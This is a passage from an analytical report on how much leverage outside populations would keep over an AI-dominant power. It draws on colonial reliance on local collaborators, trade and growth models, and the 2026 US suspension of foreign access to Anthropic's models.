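# What foreign cooperation an AI-dominant power would still need

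## What empires needed from local collaborators

European empires of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries governed most of their subjects through other subjects. Local clerks kept the records, local men filled the ranks of the police and much of the army, and chiefs collected taxes and settled disputes. Historians of empire use the word "collaborators", without implying blame, for people who served or worked with an imperial power. The Europeans could not do without them, which gave some collaborators leverage. They could obtain better treatment by withholding something the Europeans needed or by harming their interests.

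Would anything like that leverage survive if machines could do the work? In this report, an AI-dominant power is a state, or a bloc acting as one, that is so far ahead in artificial intelligence that no other state can match its economic output or force. Broad automation means that AI and robots can do nearly all mental and physical work, including administration, policing and soldiering. If such a power had broad automation, its outside population, meaning people who live under its influence but have no vote or citizenship in it, would have little labour worth withholding. They might still have other things the power wanted, such as a market, land and minerals, data for training AI, their assent, or simply the absence of rebellion. Any of these would have to replace the leverage that labour once gave, so the report first examines the colonial record.

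### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The standard account of empires' dependence on local collaborators comes from the British historian Ronald Robinson's 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. Most earlier theorists looked for the causes of empire in Europe. Robinson looked at the colonised societies and asked how a handful of European governors had managed to steer them, and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded those governors to leave. His answer to both questions was local collaboration. As Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues summarise the theory in *Cooperation and Empire*, collaborators helped to create empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them.

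Europeans were often the junior side when they began working with local rulers. When the first British representatives came to the court of Hyderabad, in southern India, in the late eighteenth century, the court saw them as possible clients or, at best, auxiliaries. The British had to adopt Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy, and the ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if they supplied troops to use against Indian adversaries.

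To maintain an empire, its rulers relied on what Robinson called bargains of collaboration. Roberts (2022) explains in *Conflicts of Colonialism*, a study of French West Africa, that colonial states were too weak, and the governments in Europe too careful with money, to repress everyone all the time. Colonial states therefore needed people to accept their rule, actively or passively, and those who did used the opportunities colonialism created to gain wealth, power and prestige. Chiefs got official backing for their positions, while clerks got a steady income and perhaps a powerful patron. These bargains were unstable, and both sides had to renegotiate them as the colonial state matured.

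Bührer and colleagues argue that one of the main causes of the end of empire was that colonial governments, starting in the late nineteenth century, replaced chiefs and similar partners with a bureaucracy and so lost touch with their subjects. If they are right, trying to depend less on one group of collaborators helped end the empires, even though the new bureaucracy also needed local staff.

The theory also covers places that no European power annexed. Historians use the term "informal empire" for cases where a power gets its way through trade and influence. The article *Informal Empire* credits the concept of collaboration with making both formal and informal empire operational. An AI-dominant power might well leave its neighbours formally independent, so informal empire may be the closer precedent.

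### How few officials there were

In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 European administrators ruled nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies. *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens 2009) draws these figures from official staff lists and colonial population records. Richens calculates an average of 27,940 people per administrator, but Niger had about 35 times as many people per administrator as the French Congo.

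Britain's presence in India was even thinner. The Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that ran the British administration, never had more than 1,200 members, according to History Today's *Administering India*, though a vast body of subordinate clerks and provincial staff worked below them. In a population of roughly 300 million, that was one member for every 250,000 people. By the wider count in Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*, 168,000 Britons lived in India in 1931, of whom 4,000 worked in civil government and 60,000 in the army and police. That was one British civil official for about every 75,000 people, and one British soldier or policeman for about every 5,000.

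| Territory | Officials counted | People per official |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo, c. 1937 | European administrators | 5,843 |
| All Belgian colonies, c. 1937 | European administrators | 18,444 |
| All French colonies, c. 1937 | European administrators | 25,209 |
| All British colonies, c. 1937 | European administrators | 37,374 |
| Nigeria, c. 1937 | European administrators | 56,428 |
| Niger, c. 1937 | European administrators | 203,076 |
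| British India, 1931 | Britons in civil government | about 75,000 |
| British India, at the service's largest | Indian Civil Service | about 250,000 |

The African and Indian rows are not directly comparable, because Richens counted only provincial and district officers and left out the central departments, technical services, police and military. The population figures are also unreliable. Richens cites a contemporary economist who called calculations from them little better than informed guesses. The ratios also depend heavily on who counts as an administrator. Historians long repeated a ratio of one to 35,000 for the Belgian Congo, which rested on a list of 316 officials and ignored 412 European agents who also did administrative work. Including the agents reduces the ratio to one to 15,084. Even allowing for these problems, the figures do not support the idea that Europeans ran the colonies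 by themselves. Matching the French Congo's ratio of administrators to people for all 90 million Africans would have taken some 15,000 administrators, five times the actual number, and even they would have needed interpreters.

The police and army followed much the same pattern. *Police Force*, in Hansard, the official record of the British parliament, gives the approved strength of the Indian police in 1927 as 1,093 officers and 195,144 other ranks, or nearly 180 men to each officer. The Indian Army's main task was to police the Indian Empire, according to British Military History's *India 1930*, and in the Second World War it grew to about 2.5 million, the largest volunteer army ever raised. Indians also held some of the senior administrative posts. On 1 January 1934, the All-India Services, which staffed those posts, had 2,115 European members and 1,256 Indian ones, a minister told parliament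 (Hansard, 1935).

Such numbers explain why Robinson, quoted by Richens, could write that indigenous collaborators more than anything else "determined the organisation and character of colonial rule."

### From need to leverage

Collaborators had power over their colonial employers, which many people who do necessary work lack, because of the kind of work they did. The colonial state needed it every day and could not stockpile next year's tax assessments or court judgments, so a refusal caused problems almost at once. An order from a district officer also went through an interpreter, then a chief, then a headman and a constable, and each of them could delay it, change it or charge for it. Nor could an army seize the work as it could a gold deposit, which keeps its value after its owners have fled. An interpreter who fled took away the knowledge of who farmed which field. Godoy (2015) similarly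 finds that local people could drive hard bargains with rival European traders but had little bargaining power once Europeans wanted minerals or land.

Officials felt this dependence. Roberts cites the historian Emily Osborn, who found that French administrators in Upper Guinea were surrounded by a "circle of iron" of interpreters and chiefs. They relied on them for information, translation and mediation, and often for food and labour. Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian of the British service, thought that the district officer could not have functioned, or even survived in the job, without native administrations, from paramount chiefs down to forestry agents.

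Dependence on local collaborators also changed policy, at least sometimes. Richens, drawing on the historian Martin Klein, writes that after their conquests in West Africa the French tolerated slavery, and even slave trading, because they depended on the acquiescence of African elites. In the British colonies, attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land conflicted with custom, which the administration had itself accepted as a basis of rule. Indirect rule, or government through existing local institutions, gave chiefs in what is now Ghana the authority they used to organise the cocoa hold-ups of the 1930s, in which farmers kept their crop off the market.

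In India, the risk that local collaborators would refuse to cooperate shows most clearly in the precautions the British took against it. After the rebellion of 1857, which began among Indian soldiers, they stationed a large number of British Army troops in the country, at continuing expense, and stopped forming regiments from a single race or religion. Concessions over senior posts came slowly by comparison. Indian politicians had been pressing for more of these posts since the 1880s, yet the Indian Civil Service had only 253 Indian members in 1924 and 367 in 1929 (Hansard, 1930), and 394 in 1934 (Hansard, 1934).

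This is decent evidence that dependence produced concessions, but weaker evidence that anyone won them by deliberately withholding work. The cocoa hold-ups are the clearest case of withholding, and there farmers withheld a crop rather than their work. In most of the other cases, officials seem to have given way in advance because they knew the damage a refusal would do.

### Who gained and who paid

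The French tolerated slavery as a concession to slave owners. The enslaved had no part in making this bargain, though it was about them. Similarly, in much of the colonial record, chiefs and clerks had leverage with colonial rulers, while the peasants under them mostly had none.

Roberts follows the career of one collaborator, Mademba Sèye, who was born in the French colonial town of Saint Louis in Senegal. Mademba started as a telegraph clerk and became interpreter and political agent to the French forces conquering the interior. In 1891 their commander made him king of Sansanding, a region on the Niger River that had never had kings. By 1900 Mademba was under house arrest, accused of extortion, rape and ritual murder. An inspector-general collected testimony from his subjects and recommended removing him. The governor-general and the minister of colonies instead sent him back to Sansanding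 with a fairly junior official to watch him, and he reigned until 1918.

This is weak evidence that the French needed their king. Roberts describes a government anxious to avoid another colonial scandal, and Mademba, who had no local claim to the throne, needed the French at least as badly as they needed him. Mademba grew cotton for French industry with the forced labour of slaves and prisoners of war. These workers had more leverage over his cotton than any complaint to Paris had given them, and production fell when they later began to demand their freedom.

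Colonial rule relied on force throughout. Where the French could not attract Africans into paid work by creating new wants, they imposed taxes that Africans had to earn wages to pay. Conquest could be far worse. Gresham College's *Exploitation and Resistance* recounts a clash in Katanga in which the army of the Belgian king's Congo lit fires at the mouth of a cave where a chief had taken refuge, and asphyxiated 178 men. Forced labour weakens the worker's position, but it does less to free the ruler from dependence, because somebody has to do the forcing. In colonial Africa that was usually an African soldier, guard or chief. Coercion also works best on tasks that an overseer can check by looking, such as carrying loads or picking cotton, so it is hard to force an interpreter to translate honestly.

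Individual collaborators were often replaceable, too. Where the British found no suitable chiefs in south-eastern Nigeria, they invented them, and elsewhere they brought in Africans from other regions to govern. But institutions with no roots in local history tended to produce disputes and rebellions, and the French failed when they tried to restore a line of kings at Segu. Colonial rulers could dismiss a particular chief or clerk with little difficulty, but the group had leverage because they could not dismiss everyone at once.

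However, the group seldom acted together. Indirect rule turned opposition inwards, and a British official in Ghana reported in 1930 that any disturbances were "invariably in the nature of 'faction fights'." Richens argues that thinly staffed colonies governed through custom, which anyone could dispute, and that this sharpened competition among Africans for land and office and left the poorest and least connected less secure. Chiefs borrowed as much as they could to fight land cases in court, and the farmers ultimately bore the cost.

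In a related criticism, Bührer and colleagues later argued that Robinson's theory divides people too neatly into colonisers and colonised, and focuses too much on high politics and deals between elites. Their volume adds soldiers, teachers, women, settlers and people on the margins who had little access to the colonial state. They are also wary of both "collaboration", which sounds like treason to French and German readers and in many former colonies, and "cooperation", which can make an exploitative relationship sound like a partnership. Official records of consent are poor evidence of it, because colonial powers often coerced people into giving such testimonials. They think slavery does not count as cooperation, even forced cooperation.

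These criticisms are right, and they change the benchmark. Labour gave many people small and very unequal amounts of leverage, much of which they used against each other. It never let "the colonised" bargain as a single group. The staffing arithmetic still holds, and Bührer and colleagues agree that the colonial state stayed weak enough to leave local people room for manoeuvre in all but extreme situations.

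### The claim about AI

Two works from 2025 apply similar reasoning to modern states and consider what happens when that dependence ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve people's interests partly because of explicit controls such as elections, and partly because they cannot run without people's labour, taxes and military service. An army drawn from the population will not tolerate unlimited harm to that population, and an individual officer can refuse an order. As AI replaces people as the source of labour, tax revenue and security, these implicit pressures fade. The explicit controls weaken too, because a government loses less by ignoring its voters.

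Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful actors care about ordinary people because people bring in a return, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by credible threats. Labour-replacing AI removes the return. Drago and Laine expect it to weaken the threats as well, through surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, so they put their hopes in democratic institutions.

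Both works cite rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing their people's work, as a partial precedent. The rest of their case is reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit pressure is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it absent. Their broader worry is that humans may lose influence altogether. Only their argument about a state's need for people applies to an AI-dominant power whose leaders stay firmly in charge of its machines.

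Both also focus mainly on a state's own citizens. Foreigners start from a worse position because they have no vote to lose, and the dominant power's officials and soldiers do not have parents and cousins among them. Any influence they have over that power must come from its need for them or from the trouble they can make, as was roughly true of colonial subjects. Even partial rights did little to change this. People from Saint Louis could vote for representatives to the French national assembly and bring their disputes before French courts. Mademba, who was born there, invoked that status and asked for a trial, but the minister of colonies refused.

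In another respect, foreigners are better placed than citizens, because many have their own governments, with territory, laws and sometimes an army, which can bargain as states. But a government's leverage is not the same as its people's, since a ruler who sells access to a mine may keep the proceeds rather than share them.

A power that needs nothing from foreigners might leave them alone, but that would be its choice, and people relying on it would have no leverage. Colonial governments squeezed their subjects for revenue, crops and soldiers, so a power that wanted none of these would have less motive for abuse. But an older theory, set out in *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010), holds that imperialism is a response to disparities of power, which somebody will always be tempted to exploit, and that the motive is secondary. AI would also make ruling cheaper. Europe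 had few colonial administrators because it would not pay for more, whereas AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues note, can be copied for the price of the computing. A territory that was never worth the administrators' salaries might be worth that price.

### Four questions

The questions below apply both to labour and to the things that might replace it. They were written for this comparison, and neither Robinson nor the writers on AI set them out in this form. The colonial answer follows each question.

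1. Does the stronger side need the thing? It needed collaborators' work daily, at any price Europe was willing to pay for empire.
2. Who can withhold it, a people or only its government? Work was in the hands of the people who did it, though chiefs controlled a good deal of other people's.
3. Can the stronger side take it by force, without the help of those who hold it? Porters and field hands could be driven, with local guards to do the driving. Judgement and local knowledge could not.
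4. What is the substitution time, meaning how long would the stronger side take to replace what the others withhold? For one clerk, perhaps weeks. For the whole class of collaborators there was no substitute on any timetable that a colonial treasury would have funded.

The last two answers put a rough ceiling on what anyone can gain by withholding. If a refusal costs the stronger side $1 billion a month, and a replacement takes six months to arrange and $2 billion to build, then giving in is worth at most $8 billion to that side, the sum of six months of losses and the cost of the replacement. If it could instead seize the thing for $3 billion, the ceiling drops to $3 billion. This calculation leaves out pride, law and fear of retaliation, and it assumes the replacement is equally good once built. Substitution time matters so much because even something vital gives little leverage if the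 other side can do without it within months.

### Three stages of automation

What an AI-dominant power still needs from foreigners will depend on how far automation has gone. If only mental work is automated, it no longer needs foreign clerks, interpreters, tax assessors or analysts, and the "circle of iron" that local staff formed around the French administrator has no equivalent. It still needs constables, soldiers, miners, builders and repair crews for physical work. They keep their leverage, and might gain some if cheap planning raises the demand for people to carry out the plans. Drago and Laine allow for such a period, in which humans are paid for manual labour until robots improve.

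Under broad automation, when machines do the physical work too, labour provides almost no leverage. But robots and computers still require parts and metals. If foreign firms or mines supply essential ones, some outsiders hold a chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can halt the rest of production. Only a few companies and governments would have this leverage, but it could be very large while it lasted.

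The power would depend on foreign supplies until the territory it controlled had the industry to mine, refine, build and repair everything it ran on. After that, foreigners could withhold only things that factories can't make, such as land, recognition or their own acquiescence. The stages may overlap, and a power could automate its offices a few years or decades before it makes all its own chips.

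In late 2026, the automation of mental work is well advanced but incomplete, the automation of physical work is far behind, and no country has a self-sufficient industrial base. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reports that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In physical work, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the best general-purpose language model it tested succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling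 a simulated humanoid. No state is AI-dominant yet. American companies make the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind them.

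## Markets and trade: what economic models predict

An AI-dominant power might still benefit from having people as customers and suppliers, even if it no longer needs their labour. Economic theory gives this some support, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the theory doesn't guarantee the weaker side any minimum earnings, and automation could push them very low.

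### Comparative advantage with cheap machines

Suppose that an hour of work in a strong country produces 6 machines or 3 shirts, and an hour in a weak country produces 1 machine or 2 shirts. The strong country is better at both, but it gives up 2 machines for each shirt it makes, while the weak country gives up only half a machine. The weak country therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in shirts.

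If the two countries trade one machine for one shirt, the strong country can move an hour of work from shirts to machines, making 3 fewer shirts and 6 more machines. It then trades 3 of those machines for 3 shirts and has 3 extra machines. The weak country moves 3 hours from machines to shirts, making 3 fewer machines and 6 more shirts. After the trade, it has as many machines as before and 3 extra shirts.

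The strong country gains from trade because its labor is limited. If its workers make shirts, they have less time to make machines, so it pays foreigners to make the shirts. AI and robots loosen this limit because the country can build more of them. If another hour of AI or robot work costs 50 cents, nobody will pay a foreign worker more than that for the same work. Trade could still happen at 45 cents an hour, and comparative advantage would technically hold, but the worker would earn $3.60 for an eight-hour day, which may not be enough to live on. The buyer would save only 40 cents a day, less than the likely cost of shipping and supervision.

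Owners of scarce resources, by contrast, can still charge high prices however cheap labour becomes. If one mine's ore saves a buyer $1,000 a tonne compared with the next best source, the mine's owner can charge nearly that much. Cheap machine labour may even raise the price by increasing demand for ore.

The 50-cent ceiling applies only to work that a machine does equally well. People may keep paying for a human guide or a handmade suit because a person does the work, but that demand seems unlikely to support whole countries.

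### Falling export prices

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how labour-saving AI could worsen these terms for poorer countries. In their model, a poor country has nothing but unskilled labour. It makes simple goods and exchanges them for consumption goods. Rich countries combine the simple goods with capital, and world output is

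Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour and α is capital's share of income. Labour gets the remaining share, 1 − α. The poor country's terms of trade are then the same thing as the wage, (1 − α)Y/L.

Korinek and Stiglitz represent automation as an increase in α. This raises total output, which tends to raise the wage, but it also cuts labour's share. The wage falls if capital per worker, K/L, is below e^(1/(1−α)). For example, if K/L is 3 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.6, world output grows by about 25% while the wage drops by about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the threshold depends on the units used to measure capital. The poor country owns no capital, so its whole income also falls by about 17%. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example of a country that sells textiles to buy food, such a loss could push unskilled workers below subsistence.

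A government could tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. A poor country in this position has no vote where the gains arise, and what it used to sell is now worth less.

Workers may fare better in the long run. A higher return on capital leads people to accumulate more of it, which raises wages again. If labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of, workers end up better off. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take the gains. If machines can fully replace workers, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources.

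In a parallel model, Korinek and Stiglitz show that AI that reduces the need for a natural resource can make countries that export it poorer in absolute terms. They mention oil exporters that rely on oil revenue to buy food, and note that exporters of rare earth metals might fare very differently.

More recent theory gives some reasons to be less pessimistic about wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, further automation raises wages even as the share falls. Korinek and Stiglitz's condition has a similar implication, since a world with enough capital per worker is above their threshold. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the disappearance of the last tasks that need a human. In that model,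 labour income goes to zero only if displacement outpaces the combined effect of better tools for the remaining workers and growth in the wider economy.

Both models describe a single economy without international trade. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) repeats Korinek and Stiglitz's warning about countries that rely on cheap labour, and argues that a theory of value must cover how the gains are distributed between countries. For an outside population, the main uncertainty is whether the last few tasks will still need human workers. Wages could hold up for decades if some human work remains essential, but broad automation, as defined here, leaves very little of it.

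### The need to sell and the need to buy

Foreigners' leverage depends on what the AI-dominant power would lose if they stopped trading with it, not on their own earnings.

Although a company that sells abroad needs the revenue, a country needs export revenue mainly to pay for imports. If it wants nothing from abroad, foreign money is of little use to it. An automated economy would still have customers if foreigners stopped buying, because whoever owns the machines receives the income from them and can spend it on houses, data centres, weapons or spacecraft. Some industries would shrink and others would grow, perhaps with a recession in between, but the country would keep its productive capacity.

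Foreign customers help cover fixed costs. Training frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) costs the same however many countries use it. But serving each customer also takes computing power. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*, though that spending covers more than serving customers. While chips are short, a foreign sale may also displace a domestic one, so foreign revenue may be worth less than it appears.

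Foreign inputs are harder to do without than foreign customers. A country can redirect production when a customer leaves, but a missing part can stop a factory. Foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment or rare earths could therefore have much more leverage than foreign shoppers. A refusal to supply may also need only one firm, while a consumer boycott needs millions of people, or their government, to give up a product they want.

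### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

A country that needed neither foreign sales nor foreign inputs might outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explains how this could happen. Davidson calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

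At present, economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that this could end once AI automates both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and so on. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The equation Davidson uses is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

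where Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

If a leader starts with an output of 60, the rest of the world starts with 40, and k = 0.001, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the rest of the world at 4%. After 15 years, the leader's output is 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600, and the rest of the world's is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

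| Years | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The others never get poorer. Their output more than doubles, and for ten years the gap grows so slowly that they might not see much cause for alarm. But the equation gives the leader infinite output shortly before year 17, which is impossible, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also assumed this growth equation rather than estimating it from data, and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

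The calculation treats each economy as closed, but if countries trade extensively, the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so on its own it would fall further behind a bloc of all other countries. With the same equation and starting outputs of 25 and 75, the American share falls below 5% after 12 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

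Davidson thinks this is plausible for the country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. Its share can't grow eightfold from 25%, so the comparison presumably concerns US output relative to the rest of the world's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Countries outside this group therefore need to keep trading with one another, while the leader has an interest in offering some of them a better deal.

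No country can currently make everything its economy needs to grow. Essential steps in making advanced chips take place in several countries, and the United States would have to rediscover the expertise of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. In this scenario, the leader would still have more than half of the remaining output and could go on to outgrow the others. It could also decouple gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of decoupling to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

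How much this matters depends on the speed of growth. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in about 19 months, and one that doubles every week does so in 11 days. But this assumes that growth continues at full speed during the interruption. If the missing input is the chips that run the AI, growth stops until somebody replaces them. Davidson's argument works better for inputs that the leader can stockpile, or can learn to make before it breaks off trade. As in the earlier comparison with colonial labour, foreign suppliers have leverage until the leader can replace them, and a leader planning a gradual exit would shorten that time in advance.

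**The spread of technology.** Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. Foreign developers can buy access to a leading model and train their own models on its outputs, and foreign manufacturers can take apart a robot. If copying were perfect and instant, both economies would grow at the same rate, and the leader in the example would stay at 60% forever.

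To stop this, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. That would make its citizens poorer in the short term and conflict with what many Americans believe about freedom and trade. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do it, as might an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian rivals by extending the current export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether the leader would otherwise exceed 90% of world output.

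He also gives a reason production might not concentrate in the leading country in the first place. AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and people who can do physical work, and most of those are in other countries. For example, American AI systems might show German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

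This is the best economic case for outsiders in these sources, but it depends on the AI companies competing with each other and on the AI-dominant power's government allowing the sales. Such a power could instead set a single monopoly price. Davidson also leaves open whether the companies would gradually buy up the foreign factories or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy the technology.

Foreign factories would also be essential only for a time. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, and that this could double in about a year after full automation. At that rate, a country that started with a quarter of it would match the present world total after two doublings, or about two years. If his estimate is right, the leader would need other countries' factories for roughly that long, though those countries would be building too.

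Members of a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might worry that some of them would later do the same to the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then leave the remaining 25 behind. Fear of this might keep countries from joining. Davidson doubts that it would stop them, because a common ideology could hold the bloc together, or AI might make it possible to enforce a promise not to split. If the leader is a single country, its government can prevent a breakaway anyway. But a small ally of the United States seems right to worry, because it would have no way to enforce such a promise once the larger members no longer needed it.

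Davidson adds that a lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that no one yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that harnessed the rest would have an enormous supply of energy without importing any. It is unclear whether the country could claim a much larger share of these resources than its share of world output, because others might see what was coming and object.

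### Richer, with less to offer

Economic growth would not restore the rest of the world's bargaining power. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (Asterisk, 2026), Anton Leicht assumes for the sake of argument that AI will transform the economy and that American developers will take most of the gains. He argues that most of the 193 countries with no frontier developer to tax or regulate would then keep getting richer, with better health and more leisure than today, but fall steadily further behind.

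Leicht is particularly concerned about middle powers, meaning countries with substantial economies but no developer of frontier AI. They could close their markets and still find something to sell, such as Japanese machines or tourism, but their exports would buy an ever smaller share of world output. Suppose a country with 3% of world output grows at 3% a year while the rest of the world grows at 15%. After 20 years it is 80% richer, but its share of world output has fallen to about 0.3%, so the rest of the world would lose little if the country stopped trading.

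Someone who cares only about living standards might find that future acceptable. Leicht replies partly that we underestimate how good life at the centre could become. The more important reply here is that a country in this position has little industrial or military power and depends on the goodwill of states that have little reason to want anything from it.

The argument depends on frontier models keeping a real advantage over slightly older ones. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht conceded that a few months' lead in research may not matter much while it takes two years to get a new product off the production line. He expects the lead to matter more as manufacturing speeds up, because the leader can patent discoveries first and start each round of improvements earlier. In areas such as hacking and financial trading, where rival AIs compete directly, even a small lead may matter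 already.

Leicht thinks middle powers would make things worse by trying to become self-sufficient. Firms without the best AI would become uncompetitive and need protection too, so trade barriers would spread. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with, while middle powers would be growing more slowly.

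Leicht recommends that other countries specialise in things that AI makes scarcer, such as skilled manufacturing, key parts of the chip supply chain, and sites for data centres that a country could offer in return for access to AI. He admits that none of these positions is permanent and that equipment can become obsolete, but they give countries time, and money to invest in whatever becomes scarce next. Reed notes in the introduction to the interview that the United States would meanwhile have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut out these suppliers, which is the gradual decoupling that Davidson describes.

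### What happened when Washington cut off foreign customers

These predictions are theoretical, but in 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to frontier models, which is some evidence that it places limited value on foreign sales.

The restrictions began in April, Leicht writes, when Anthropic gave a selected group access to a model called Claude Mythos 5. The initial group included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic proposed to widen access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model in existence. OpenAI also limited the release of its leading cybersecurity model.

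On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order that went much further. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's employees, from using Mythos 5 and the more widely used Fable 5. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

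*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the restrictions ended. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on AI they might lose from one day to the next. Anthropic also objected. It said the government seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

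Anthropic's foreign revenue, about $1.5 billion in 2025, puts a rough upper limit on the foreign sales at stake. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief report on the company's stock-market filing, puts about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States. Total revenue that year was $4.6 billion. Foreigners account for a much larger share of consumer use than of revenue. In September 2025, Malay Mail (2025) reported that, according to the company, nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from abroad. Consumer use brings in relatively little money, and subscriptions made up under 20% of 2025 revenue.

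Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. According to Sacra, revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the suspension, and $17.0 billion in the third, or about $184 million a day. Even at the higher third-quarter rate, 19 days of sales come to $3.5 billion. If a third of that was foreign, the foreign sales at stake were about $1.2 billion, which the American economy, at roughly $30 trillion a year, produces in about 20 minutes. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

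The estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the money mattered much to the US government, even though one company's figures can't represent the whole industry and the foreign share may have changed since 2025. The money matters more to the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, says Anthropic told investors that similar restrictions could recur and could seriously damage its reputation.

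Foreign complaints could have helped to restore access, but the timing is also consistent with other explanations. American customers had lost the same models, and on these figures they were worth about twice as much to the company as foreign customers. Fable also came back with tighter safeguards, which suggests that the government wanted a fix for its security problem and got one. I think the episode is good evidence that Washington will forgo foreign sales for a few weeks, but very weak evidence about how it would behave over years. Davidson's scenario remains untested because the government was not trying to outgrow anyone.

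The larger cost may come later, as customers look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the directive with American control of satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally.

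Copying frontier AI would be harder. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of competing at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, and that two countries hold about 90% of the necessary computing power. Leicht told Reed that a group of allied democracies might build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, though he doubts they will. They could afford it, but they would need some 3 million advanced American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell them.

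The more readily available alternative is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and whose weights anyone with enough computing power can download and run. British and American government testers found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. That is clearly worse, but good enough to tempt a customer who fears another suspension. American companies therefore have a reason to lobby against restrictions, since banned customers may switch to Chinese models. An AI-dominant power would by definition have no rival of comparable strength, so its foreign customers could only threaten to switch to something much worse.

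## Land and minerals: colonies and oil states that needed little local labour

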